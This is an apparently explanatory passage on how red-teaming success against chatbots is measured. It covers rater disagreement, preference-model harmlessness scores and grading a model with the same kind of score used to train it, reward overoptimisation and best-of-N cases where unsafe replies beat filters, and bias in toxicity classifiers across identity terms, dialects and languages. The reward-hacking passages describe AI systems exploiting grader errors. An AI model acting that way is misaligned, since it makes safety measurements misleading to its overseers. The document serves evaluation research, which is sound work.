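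Raters' identities had some effect. Members of the group under attack judged that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other raters, but the two groups did not clearly differ on stereotypes. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated panels of five raters for pictures from image generators. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged 24 to 28 cases of bias that other panels had marked safe. Anthropic could not look for such effects among its attackers because it had collected their demographic details anonymously.

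Personal standards may matter more than group membership. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that people's rating habits and moral values predict their safety verdicts better than broad demographic categories do. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, four raters put categories of harmful prompts in almost the same order, but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. When they judged individual replies as harmful or safe, kappa averaged only 0.31. Raters can agree on which content is worse and still disagree about how bad it must be to count as harmful, which is another reason to trust comparisons of average ratings more than a success rate.

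In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful the same 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Ratings varied most for requests of middling to fairly high harm, and less for plainly harmless or terrible ones. A red team that records only blatant failures should therefore see more agreement than one that looks for subtle ones. Features of the request explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, while raters' traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the researchers allowed traits to interact.

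Replacing people with language models reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting safety verdicts on 10% to 20% of samples, even when both came from the same family.

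## Harmlessness scores from a preference model

Anthropic's other measure of success was a harmlessness score from a preference model. At each turn, attackers chose the more harmful of two replies, and the model was trained on those choices. It can score any reply, so Ganguli and colleagues could grade every attack on one scale instead of relying on each attacker's own standards.

### From choices to scores

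The method comes from two earlier Anthropic papers. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) took an ordinary language model and added an output that gives a single score at the end of a text. They trained it first on public material that reflects people's judgments, such as Stack Exchange answers and Wikipedia edits that undo vandalism, and then on smaller sets of comparisons. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied the method to about 44,000 comparisons from red teaming, leaving out choices where the attacker had reported only the weakest preference. Their preference model scores a reply together with the whole conversation before it, so it could in principle give a low score to "Pretty much" as an answer to the question about pensioners.

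The difference between two scores predicts which reply people would prefer:

probability that A is preferred to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

In red teaming, the preferred reply is the one the attacker did not pick as more harmful. If reply A scores 1 and reply B scores −1, the formula gives a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−2), or 88%, that A is preferred. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%.

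Training adjusts the scores to reduce a penalty, called the loss, for each comparison:

loss = log(1 + e^(score of the more harmful reply − score of the less harmful reply))

With scores of 1 and −1, the loss is 0.13 if the attacker picked B as more harmful and 2.13 if the attacker picked A. A larger gap between the scores would reduce the first loss but increase the second. If 88% of attackers would pick B, the average loss is lowest when the gap is about 2.

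The gap between two scores therefore reflects how predictable the choice is, not how much worse one reply is. The gap may be 4 if nearly everyone can tell that one reply is slightly ruder than the other. But if attackers are evenly split over whether an insult is worse than dangerous medical advice, the gap should be zero, even if the advice could kill someone.

### Why zero is not a boundary

Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the differences between them, so the predictions and the loss stay the same. Bai and colleagues say that the absolute value of a score has no meaning. To compare preference models, they subtracted each model's average score on a reference set of several thousand samples, and they note that different charts may use different sets. A score of zero is therefore the average for whichever set they used. If most of the replies in that set were harmful, a reply that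 scored zero could be harmful too.

The lowest scores in Anthropic's attacks centre on about 0, with a longer tail on the negative side. Ganguli and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the attackers were good at drawing out harmful replies. The tail shows that some replies scored far below the usual level, but the position of the centre doesn't indicate how many attacks succeeded.

Scores are also hard to compare between conversations, because attackers only compared two replies to the same message. They never had to judge whether a tip for burglars was worse than a joke about pensioners. Raising the score of every reply about burglary by 5 would leave the loss unchanged, so the comparisons do not directly determine how the two topics should rank. The researchers nevertheless averaged scores over thousands of conversations on different topics.

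The same network scores replies on every topic, and what it learns from one topic probably carries over to others. Bai and colleagues found some evidence of this when they scored the chatbots' first replies in Facebook's Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data. Replies that people had labelled harmful scored significantly lower than the rest, so the scores are at least roughly comparable between conversations. But a difference between the two groups does not show how often a harmful reply scores above a harmless one.

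The name "harmlessness score" is also a simplification, as Ganguli and colleagues explain in a footnote. They trained the preference model on comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness, because an assistant can be harmless by refusing to help. The two goals conflict so strongly that when Bai and colleagues trained preference models on only one kind of comparison, the models did much worse than chance on the other. Mixing the two is sensible for training an assistant, but it makes the score harder to interpret as a measure of harm. A curt refusal might score lower because it is unhelpful, so part of the difference between two assistants' scores might be unrelated to safety.

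### The worst reply in a conversation

Ganguli and colleagues graded each attack by scoring every reply from the assistant and keeping the lowest score. If four replies score 1.2, 0.8, −2.1 and 1.0, the conversation gets −2.1. The average, about 0.2, would hide the one reply that an attacker would care about.

The drawback is that the lowest score depends on how long the conversation lasts. An extra reply can lower the minimum but can never raise it. Suppose that an assistant's scores vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, follow a bell curve and are independent of each other. The expected lowest score is then:

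| Replies in the conversation | Expected lowest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.56 |
| 4 | −1.03 |
| 8 | −1.42 |

The assistant is equally harmful in every row. Anthropic's attackers could decide when to stop, so some might have stopped after an immediate shocking reply, and others might have kept trying after a refusal. If so, the measure would have made resistant assistants look worse than they were. The average score does not have this bias, and the researchers report that using it did not significantly change their results. Conversation length is therefore unlikely to explain the main differences between the assistants.

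### Where the two measures agree and where they differ

| Comparison | Attackers' ratings | Lowest harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and prompted models | No clear difference | Little difference, except that the largest plain model appeared less harmful than the largest prompted one |
| Rejection sampling | Hardest to attack | Hardest to attack, though level with RLHF at the largest size |
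| RLHF models as they grow | No clear trend | Harder to attack |
| Other models as they grow | No clear trend | No clear trend |

Neither measure showed a benefit from prompting, although earlier tests had. Askell and colleagues had used 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, half of them toxic, and scored the continuations with an open-source toxicity classifier. Larger models were more toxic when the prompt did not include the example conversations. Adding the conversations reduced toxicity, and on toxic openings it did so more for larger models. But none of the 14 example conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation. The examples may have taught the model to be polite, which is enough to keep it from continuing a rude sentence but does little to stop it from helping a person who asks politely for something harmful.

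The odd result for the largest plain model may come from how the researchers built the measure. They trained the preference model on attacks against the largest prompted model. The transcripts of those attacks consist of the replies that attackers picked as more harmful, so training had already lowered the scores of many of those replies. The plain model's replies were not in the training data. Bai and colleagues usually trained on each comparison only once, which limits this effect but may not remove it.

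Only the harmlessness score showed that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, and this became the paper's headline finding. The abstract says that RLHF models are "increasingly difficult to red team as they scale", but doesn't mention that the attackers' own ratings showed no such trend.

Conversations that attackers rated as more successful tended to have lower harmlessness scores. But Ganguli and colleagues found a wide spread of scores at every rating, so they report both measures. Some spread is expected because the rating covers the whole conversation and depends on what the attacker wanted, while the score comes from a single reply.

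Averages can also make an assistant look safer than it is. When the researchers plotted all the scores, rejection sampling and RLHF had clearly better averages, but both still had many conversations with very low scores.

### Training and grading with the same kind of score

The main objection to the headline result is that the researchers graded the models with the same kind of score used to steer them. Both RLHF and rejection sampling steer an assistant towards replies that a preference model scores highly. In a footnote, Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that they expected RLHF models to do well on this measure by design.

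A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a preference model's score is the sum of a reply's true harmlessness and an unrelated error, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 16 replies will score about 2.5 points above the average reply. On average, half of that gain is true harmlessness and half is error, because picking the highest score also favours replies that the model scores too high. If the same preference model grades the chosen replies, the measured improvement will be 2.5 points. With another preference model that is equally accurate but makes unrelated errors, it would be 1.25 points.

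So a real improvement could look twice as large as it is, which would exaggerate the difference between RLHF models and plain ones. The exaggeration could explain the trend with size only if it were greater for larger models.

This could have happened because the researchers trained each RLHF model with a preference model of matching size. If they then used the largest preference model to score all the attacks, theyScored the largest RLHF model against its own training target and the smaller ones against a target they hadn't been trained to meet. Bai and colleagues saw something similar in their own training runs, where assistants trained with preference models of their own size eventually did badly when scored by the largest preference model. But they also found that larger preference models are more robust, so larger assistants may have had better training and actually become less harmful,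 which would also make the score rise with size.

The rejection sampling models had the same matching of sizes, yet their scores showed no trend. This is weak evidence against the idea that matching alone produced the RLHF result, because choosing among 16 replies exploits a preference model's errors much less than a long training run can.

Bai and colleagues had already tried a better way to grade an assistant. They split their comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half, then used the first model to train assistants and the second to test them. The two models' scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model gave higher scores than the second. This suggests that the assistants had begun to exploit the first model's errors. The researchers add that the two models may share some errors, since both learned from the same kind of data.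 Even so, grading the red-team attacks with a preference model that wasn't used to train the assistants would have answered much of the objection.

### What the attackers' ratings can settle

An attacker's rating does not depend on the preference model's calculations, so it cannot repeat that model's errors. Rejection sampling models were the hardest to attack on both measures, which is good evidence that the difference was not an artefact of circular grading. Human judgments also give some support to RLHF. Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers who compared replies directly found models trained to be both helpful and harmless much less harmful.

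The ratings are much less useful for judging how harmlessness changes with model size. If attackers adjusted their expectations to each model, their ratings could hide a real improvement. Ganguli and colleagues also found that their main results held when they used one measure to help predict the other. Larger RLHF models still had better harmlessness scores after an adjustment for how successful the attackers felt. The same result would appear whether the ratings failed to reflect a real improvement or the preference model's scores showed one that did not exist.

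Reviewers could have settled the question by rating attacks on RLHF models of all three sizes without knowing each model's size. They rated 500 attacks on the largest RLHF model but none on the smaller two. Anthropic published the attacks, so other researchers can still run this test. Until someone does, it is reasonable to think that RLHF made the assistants safer, but the claim that it worked better in larger models rests on a measure that could have produced the trend even if there was no real difference.

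### Text unlike the training data

The preference model's scores for the attackers' written plans averaged about 1, so the plans appeared less harmful than the replies they led to. But Ganguli and colleagues note that the preference model wasn't trained on descriptions like these.

A plan such as "ask how to poison a neighbour's dog" (an invented example) contains no instructions for poisoning. If an assistant wrote it in a conversation, it would be strange but not very useful to a poisoner. A high harmlessness score could therefore be correct for the sentence but give researchers no information about the attacker's intentions. It is also unclear what a one-point difference between a plan and a reply would mean, since no attacker ever compared a plan with a reply.

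Bai and colleagues give a clearer case of an error on unusual text. They wrote two answers to a question about American presidential elections, one an admission of ignorance and the other a fluent explanation with mistakes, including the wrong number of electors. Their preference models scored the second much higher. The comparisons used to train the models contained only text from language models, and the researchers suggest that this is why a human-written answer caused such a bad error.

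### How well preference models judge safety

Even on familiar text, the quality of a preference model's scores is limited by the quality of the choices it learns from. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide what "harmful" meant. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of about 320 test comparisons, which covered helpfulness as well as harm. Guessing would give 50%. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the published comparisons, criticises their poor quality and the lack of a definition of harmlessness. Developers had by then used the data to train more than 200 models.

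Good replies are also harder to rank than bad ones. The final preference model in Bai and colleagues' study predicted 74% of crowdworkers' choices between replies from the original prompted model, 70% with rejection sampling and 67% with RLHF. The rejection sampling and RLHF comparisons are almost all about helpfulness, but the problem applies to harmlessness too. In an earlier version of the RLHF model, harmlessness scores rose to the top of the range in the training data, where the preference model had few examples to learn from. By then the assistant was recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

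Later preference models, which developers now usually call reward models, do well on clear cases. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models could pick the one right reply out of four. On 450 safety questions, the leading models were right 88% to 97% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These results are not directly comparable with the Anthropic figures, because the researchers avoided questions on which users might disagree and checked every example by hand. They describe each set of four as one reply that declines the request and three that comply, so a reward model that just favoured refusals would also score well.

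Malik and colleagues conclude that high accuracy on such a test is necessary but not sufficient for good training. They trained a language model with 17 different reward models and measured its general abilities. Some of the top scorers on the benchmark gave poor results because they were built on a different base model from the one being trained. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested reward models on altered inputs and found that nearly all of them had a high risk of unreliable judgments on safety questions.

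### When optimisation finds the errors

A preference model can be accurate on ordinary replies and still fail when a developer searches for the replies it scores highest. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Gao and colleagues used a fixed reward model in place of human judgment and trained a second model to imitate it. As they trained a language model to score higher on the second model, its score on the original rose and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it occurs in RLHF, in training directly on people's preferences, and when a developer only picks the highest-scoring of several replies.

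*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible replies to one question:

| Reply | How often the model writes it | True acceptability | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model ranks the two common replies correctly, so it would do well in an ordinary test. But it gives its highest score to the rare third reply, which is the least acceptable. A developer who draws 16 samples and shows the one with the highest score will show this reply about 28% of the time, because that is how often it appears at least once among the 16. With 100 samples, the figure is 87%. If the developer also grades the results with the same reward model, this reply will get the highest grade.

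*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that adding a safety filter does not necessarily prevent this. The filter removes replies that it classifies as unsafe, and a reward model then picks the best of the rest. Suppose that 1% of all replies are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe reply. The system will then return an unsafe reply at least 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% with 500. This can happen even when the filter's average error is tiny, if the few unsafe replies that pass are also the ones that the reward model scores highest.

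These are worst cases. With only 16 samples, Anthropic's rejection sampling models could not have exploited rare errors very far, and judging by the attackers' ratings, the preference model seems to have removed much more harm than it let through. RLHF can exploit such errors further, because training can make a rare reply common.

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test of circular grading in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. They trained two small open models, Llama and Qwen, with rewards from Jev, a commercial classifier that gives the probability that a reply is harmful. Before training, they checked Jev against human labels. It rated 30 of 267 harmful replies harmless with at least 93% confidence, and it never rated a harmless reply harmful with that much confidence. Training could therefore exploit Jev's confident errors in only one direction.

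The researchers had a separate classifier measure harm during training. When they used Jev's probability as the reward, harm that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 runs. Other harm mostly fell faster, so in most runs a growing share of what remained was harm that Jev could not detect. In the two runs where they replaced the probability with a yes or no, undetected harm increased. A version that also rewarded helpfulness cut the success rate of attacks on Llama in a standard test from 28.7% to 3.3% or less.

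If Anthropic's preference models behaved similarly, its RLHF models did become less harmful, but the harmlessness score overstated the improvement. Regrading the attacks with another classifier might correct only part of the overstatement. Two other safety classifiers that Lee and colleagues tested missed 15 and 16 of the 30 harmful replies that Jev had confidently passed. The first would have missed only about three if its errors had been independent of Jev's. People also found ten harmful replies among those Jev had confidently passed late in training, and none of the language models the researchers tried as judges caught more than one of the ten. To find out what a preference model has missed, people would need to read a sample of the replies it scored as most harmless.

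## Errors on identity terms and dialects

Classifiers and preference models make more mistakes on texts that mention certain groups and, as a separate problem, on texts written in certain dialects. A classifier that reacts to the name of a group gives a high toxicity score to "I am a gay man", while one that reacts to dialect rates a friendly remark in African American English, a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak, as more toxic than the same remark in standard American English.

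Researchers can test for errors on identity terms by replacing one word with another. Errors on dialects are harder to isolate because grammar, spelling and vocabulary all vary together, and rewriting a sentence in another dialect may also change its meaning. In red teaming, either kind of error can cause a harmless reply to be recorded as a successful attack.

### How a group's name comes to predict toxicity

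Jigsaw's own researchers reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) that early classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". They traced the fault to the training data, in which "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. For "queer" the figures were 0.3% and 0.06%. "Black" was only slightly more common in toxic comments (0.7%) than overall (0.6%).

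Bayes' rule turns these frequencies into the share of comments with a given word that were toxic:

share toxic = frequency in toxic comments × share of all comments that are toxic ÷ frequency in all comments

The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of comments were toxic, as in a test set from the same source, then about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic (3% × 9.6% ÷ 0.5%), compared with 11% for "black". A classifier that labeled every comment containing "gay" as toxic would have been right about most of them. The trained classifier had seen too few harmless comments with the word to learn to distinguish them from toxic ones.

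To correct this, the researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words. They didn't need to label each passage because articles are rarely toxic, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were harmless. For each word, they added enough passages to bring its share of toxic examples into line with that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long comments because toxic comments tend to be short. As a control, they trained another classifier with 4,620 random passages.

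The researchers tested the classifiers on 77,000 sentences made from templates, half of them toxic, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [identity]". For each identity term, they measured how far its false positive rate was from the overall rate, then added up these distances. The total fell from 74.1 to 52.9 with the repair and rose to 77.7 with the random passages. One classifier's total for the 51 terms cannot exceed 51, so these figures are probably sums over the ten copies of each classifier that the researchers trained. If so, the repair reduced the average distance from about 15 percentage points to about 10.

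Adding new examples for identity terms barely affected accuracy on ordinary comments, so it was well worth doing, but it left most of the disparity in place. The researchers had also drawn up the list of terms by hand, and any group missing from it got no new examples.

### Correct within a group, wrong between groups

A classifier can separate toxic from harmless comments about every group and still treat the groups unequally. To show the difference, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, split up the AUC, the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. Their subgroup AUC uses only comments that mention one group. A second measure compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that do not. The following scores are invented:

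| | Harmless comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Mention gay people | 0.52, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.90 |
| Do not mention gay people | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.56, 0.70 |

Both toxic comments about gay people score higher than both harmless ones, so the subgroup AUC is a perfect 1.0. The second measure compares the harmless comments about gay people, which score 0.52 and 0.60, with the other toxic comments, which score 0.56 and 0.70. One of the four pairs is in the wrong order, so this measure is 0.75. A threshold of 0.5 would flag both harmless comments about gay people and neither of the other harmless comments.

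Borkan and colleagues applied these measures to the first version of Perspective's toxicity model and to the sixth, which Jigsaw had built with the repair. On the template sentences, which all name some group, the results included:

| Term | Subgroup AUC, first version | Subgroup AUC, sixth version | Harmless with the term against toxic with other terms, first version | The same, sixth version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
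| homosexual | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| black | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The classifier's first version gave a harmless sentence with the word "homosexual" a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence about another group 57% of the time. The sixth version did so 9% of the time.

A group's name can also raise scores even when toxic sentences still score higher than harmless ones. With the sixth version, a harmless sentence containing "black" scored higher than a harmless sentence about another group in about 82% of pairs, compared with 76% for the first version. This shift might not affect a success rate with a high threshold, but it would affect an average toxicity score and expected maximum toxicity, the main measure in *RealToxicityPrompts*.

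Template sentences are easy to classify, so the researchers also collected 1.8 million real comments and had people mark which groups were mentioned in 450,000 of them. The bias was greater on the real comments than on the templates. It mostly raised the scores of harmless comments, especially those about Black, gay and Jewish people. The repair helped with short comments, where Jigsaw had added most of the extra examples, but made little difference when comments of all lengths were taken together. The groups that saw no improvement included Black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no examples.

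An accurate classifier would give comments that mention gay people a higher average score, because 28% of them in this collection were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. The error is that harmless comments about gay people score too high. The 28% rate comes from people arguing online. A chatbot's replies about gay people may be toxic less often, and a classifier that has learned the rate from comment sections would then score them too high.

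### Short sentences and long ones

Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, found a similar pattern for mentions of disability. Perspective scored "I am a tall person" at 0.03, "I am a blind person" at 0.39, "I am a deaf person" at 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" at 0.62. With a threshold of 0.5, only the last would count as toxic. In AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"*, a sentence agreeing with a previous comment scored 32% when it began "As a Black woman" and 3% when it began "As a French man".

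Examples like these may exaggerate the usual error, because a group's name makes up much of such a short sentence. A red team would therefore expect more of these false alarms from a chatbot that answers in a few words than from one that writes paragraphs. Hutchinson and colleagues also took 1,000 sentences from Reddit and replaced "he" or "she" with 56 phrases for disabled people. Phrases that disability guidelines recommend, such as "a blind person", raised the score by only 0.007 on average, compared with 0.057 for phrases they advise against, such as "a sight-deficient person". A rise of 0.007 would move very few texts across a threshold, although some types of disability had a larger effect than others.

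The researchers looked for a cause in Jigsaw's published collection of real comments. The 4,889 comments labelled as mentioning mental illness were unusually likely to mention homelessness, guns and drugs, and 21% of them were toxic. A classifier trained on them may therefore link mental illness with toxicity because it often appears alongside these topics, even where nobody has insulted a person with a mental illness.

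### Replies that reject an insult

A chatbot that objects to a hateful question usually has to name the group and may repeat the insult. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, tested how well classifiers handle such sentences. They wrote 3,728 short test cases in 29 categories, some hateful and some harmless but similar in wording. Five annotators checked each case, with very high agreement (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.93). In December 2020 the researchers ran the cases through Perspective and applied a threshold of 0.5 to its identity attack score, which is closer to hate speech than its toxicity score.

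Perspective correctly flagged 89.5% of the hateful cases. Its errors on the main kinds of harmless case were very uneven:

| Harmless cases | Number | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing that attacks nobody | 100 | 2% |
| Neutral statements about a group | 126 | 16% |
| Positive statements about a group | 189 | 46% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 81 | 72% |
| Objections that refer to a hateful statement | 141 | 82% |
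| Objections that quote a hateful statement | 173 | 84% |
| Negated hate, such as "No [identity] deserves to die" | 133 | 96% |

Perspective was good at recognising harmless swearing, so it did more than match rude words. It also classified most neutral mentions of a group correctly, which fits with Jigsaw's repairs. It did badly on harmless sentences that combined a group's name with strong language about the group, even if that language was positive or the speaker was condemning it.

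This pattern could make a safer chatbot look worse. Suppose a red team asks two chatbots 100 hateful questions each. The first agrees with the insult 50 times and changes the subject 50 times. The second quotes the insult and objects to it every time. If the rates in the table applied and the classifier never flagged a change of subject, the classifier would flag about 45 of the first chatbot's replies and 84 of the second's.

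The real effect is probably smaller, because Röttger and colleagues chose difficult harmless cases, the cases average only nine words, and most red teams that used Perspective relied on its toxicity score. Facebook and DeepMind trained their own classifiers on conversations, where the previous turn may show that the chatbot's reply is an objection. A red team could still check for the problem with little effort by reading the flagged replies that disagree with the user.

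Perspective classified between 79.6% and 80.8% of cases correctly for each of the seven groups in the test. One of the academic classifiers got only 35% right for women and around 70% for the other groups. Perspective's result is reassuring, but its accuracy for a group might hardly change even if the group's name raised scores, because losses on harmless cases could be offset by gains on hateful ones, which make up most of the test. The seven groups are also all common targets of abuse, so the test does not compare them with groups that are not, such as white men or tall people.

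### Words that depend on the speaker

Some words are insulting when outsiders use them but friendly when members of the group do. Perspective flagged all 19 harmless test sentences containing a reclaimed form of a slur against Black people and all 32 containing reclaimed slurs against gay men, but only 4 of the 15 containing reclaimed uses of "bitch". A classifier can have difficulty distinguishing the two uses without information about the writer, but most of these sentences had other signs of friendly use, which human annotators recognised.

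In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) studied what linguists call mock impoliteness, a style of talk whose meaning depends on the speaker. LGBTQ people trade insults in fun, partly to cope with hostility from others. The researchers used Perspective to score tweets from prominent American drag queens, and it rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than white nationalists' accounts.

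The classifier may have applied its definition correctly. Perspective's annotators could label a comment as toxic because it was rude, and a mock insult is rude if taken literally. But a white nationalist can argue politely that a minority should leave the country, and Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically missed this kind of implicit hate. Both scores could be reasonable measurements of rudeness. If so, the mistake was to use rudeness as a measure of harm, and a classifier that predicted the same labels more accurately would produce the same result.

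Switching to an open classifier does not avoid the problem. Hartmann and colleagues note that Detoxify, according to its documentation, scores swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Either tool would score a chatbot's replies as toxic if it joined in a user's friendly swearing.

USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) reports a similar pattern among ordinary users. Classifiers were more likely to misjudge tweets by non-binary people as toxic, and scores were higher for gender groups with less representation. The researchers suggest that the algorithms mistake language common in queer communities for harmful language. These tweets may not name any group, so stopping classifiers from reacting to words like "gay" would not be enough to correct the scores.

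### African American English

African American English raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw's Perspective flagged it disproportionately, and they cite 2019 research by Sap and colleagues and 2021 research by another team as evidence that academic classifiers do so too.

The disparity could have several causes. Annotators who do not speak the dialect may mistake a friendly expression for an insult. Their instructions may be to judge the words without considering who is speaking. Or the training data may contain the dialect mostly in quarrels, so that its spellings come to predict toxicity, as the word "gay" did. These causes require new annotators, new instructions and new examples, respectively. Because Jigsaw did not document its annotation, outsiders can measure the disparity but cannot tell which of these caused it.

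The choice of annotators can affect the labels a classifier learns from. Hartmann and colleagues cite 2022 work by Sap and colleagues for the point that annotators' backgrounds and beliefs influence what they label as toxic in borderline cases. If annotators share a misunderstanding of a dialect, a classifier trained on their labels will learn the same error.

Biased labels make the bias harder to measure as well as to remove. If biased annotators label friendly tweets in African American English as toxic, a classifier that flags those tweets appears to be right, and the measured false positive rate for the dialect is too low. To find the real rate, researchers need labels from people who know the dialect.

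Researchers also need to know which texts are in the dialect. Social media posts seldom come with that information, so researchers often use a second classifier to infer the dialect from the words, and its mistakes can make the measured gap too small or too large. Suppose that a toxicity classifier wrongly flags 20% of harmless posts in African American English and 5% of other harmless posts. If 30% of the posts that the dialect classifier selects are not really in the dialect, and these are flagged at the same 5% rate as other posts, the measured rate for the dialect will be 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 5%, or 15.5%. The measured gap is then smaller than the true one. It can be larger than the true one if the dialect classifier relies heavily on slang and swear words, because it will then select the posts that a toxicity classifier is most likely to flag and miss dialect posts without those words.

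Rewriting the same text in two dialects avoids this sorting, but the rewritten version may sound unnatural or be ruder than the original, and then a higher score is partly correct. The best evidence would come from pairs of texts that speakers of the dialect wrote or checked for equal meaning and tone.

### Other countries and other languages

English also varies from country to country, and here Perspective both raised false alarms and missed abuse. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, give some striking pairs of scores:

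| Text | Score | Comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a Tamilian!" | 0.74 | The same with "Californian" | 0.17 |
| A prayer for suffering "muslims" | 0.67 | The same with "people" | 0.36 |
| A complaint about "presstitutes" | 0.18 | The same with "prostitutes in the press" | 0.71 |
| A Hindi insult, followed by "let it go!" | 0.10 | The same with an equivalent English insult | 0.97 |

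With a threshold of 0.5, a chatbot that swore at an Indian user in Hindi would pass, and one that correctly called the user a Tamilian would fail. High false positive and false negative rates can therefore affect the same users.

The researchers wanted to find such words without listing them in advance. They took 73 million tweets from seven countries, including India, Nigeria and Mexico, and picked out words that were unusually common in the tweets that Perspective scored as toxic. They then put each word into 33 template sentences that ranged from friendly to hostile and recorded how much it changed the scores. Words such as "muslim" and "feminist" raised the scores most in the middle of the range, where a sentence could be read as friendly or hostile. Extreme insults gave every sentence a high score. Some local slurs had little effect, which suggests that they were rare in Perspective's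 training data.

To check which of these reactions were mistakes, the researchers asked 25 people in each country how offensive the words were. The answers mostly matched their expectations, but they had expected a group of words including "feminist", "junkie" and "maggot" to be mild, and Nigerian raters found them more offensive than that. Outsiders can therefore also misjudge which reactions are false alarms, so a red team should have people from the country where a chatbot will operate judge its replies, even if everyone involved speaks English.

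The same threshold can also be strict in one language and lenient in another, which complicates comparisons between languages. Nogara and colleagues collected German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and machine-translated them into English. The median toxicity score was 0.132 for the originals and 0.012 for the translations. The difference was greatest among the highest-scoring tweets, which are the ones a threshold affects. In a sample of 10,000, a threshold of 0.7 removed ten times more German tweets than translations.

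The researchers checked whether machine translation had softened some of the insults by comparing Italian tweets with their translations, and found almost no difference. They also translated Italian tweets into German and English and got similar results, so German itself seems to have raised the scores. Summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher in German, although encyclopedia text is unlikely to be toxic.

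The German scores also bunched together in a way that natural variation would not produce, with ten exact values accounting for more than a tenth of all scores. The researchers found no words or special characters that explained this and suspect a technical fault in the model. A developer who compared a chatbot's German and English success rates at one threshold would have measured differences in Perspective's scoring as well as in the chatbot's behaviour. Nogara and colleagues obtained their scores in 2022 and 2023, so the size of the difference may not apply to earlier versions of Perspective.

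### How unequal errors reverse a comparison

Unequal false positive rates can exaggerate a difference between groups, and can also change which group appears worse off. In an invented test, a red team collects 1,000 chatbot replies about each of two groups, A and B. Replies about A are harmful twice as often as replies about B, and the classifier catches 80% of the harmful replies about either group. It wrongly flags 1% of the harmless replies about A but 8% of those about B, perhaps because they contain B's name.

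| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 60 | 30 |
| Harmful replies flagged | 48 | 24 |
| Harmless replies | 940 | 970 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 9 | 78 |
| All replies flagged | 57 | 102 |

The red team would report a success rate of 5.7% for group A and 10.2% for group B. The developer would then work on the chatbot's treatment of group B, even though the problem is actually smaller there.

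The formula that estimates the true rate from an observed rate makes the comparison between groups less accurate if the red team uses one false positive rate for everyone. Across both groups, the classifier flags 87 of 1,910 harmless replies, or 4.6%. Using that rate for both groups gives corrected rates of about 1.6% for A and 7.4% for B. With separate false positive rates of 1% for A and 8% for B, the formula gives the true rates, 6% for A and 3% for B.

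Measuring the separate rates takes a lot of labelling. If people check 300 harmless replies about group B and find that the classifier flagged 8% of them, the real rate could easily be anywhere from 5% to 11%. The corrected success rate for B could be anywhere from zero to about 7%, which is too wide a range to tell whether B is better or worse off than A. With 3,000 harmless replies, the range narrows to between about 1.5% and 4.5%, below A's 6%.

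The same reasoning applies to dialects. If a chatbot adopts its user's way of speaking and the classifier is more likely to flag African American English as toxic, attacks by speakers of that dialect will seem to succeed more often.

### What detoxification does to a model

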